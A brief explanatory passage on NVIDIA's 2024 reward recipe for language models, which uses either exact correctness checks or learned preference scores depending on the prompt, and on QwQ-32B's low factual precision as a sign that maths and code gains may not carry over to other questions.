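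NVIDIA's 2024 recipe uses either an exact correctness check or a learned preference score depending on the prompt, rather than scoring correctness and other qualities of the same answer separately. A maths problem gets an exact check, while a question about cooking pasta in Denver gets a learned score for everything, including whether the explanation is true. The low factual precision of the reasoning model QwQ-32B suggested that gains from better checking on maths and code need not carry over to such questions.
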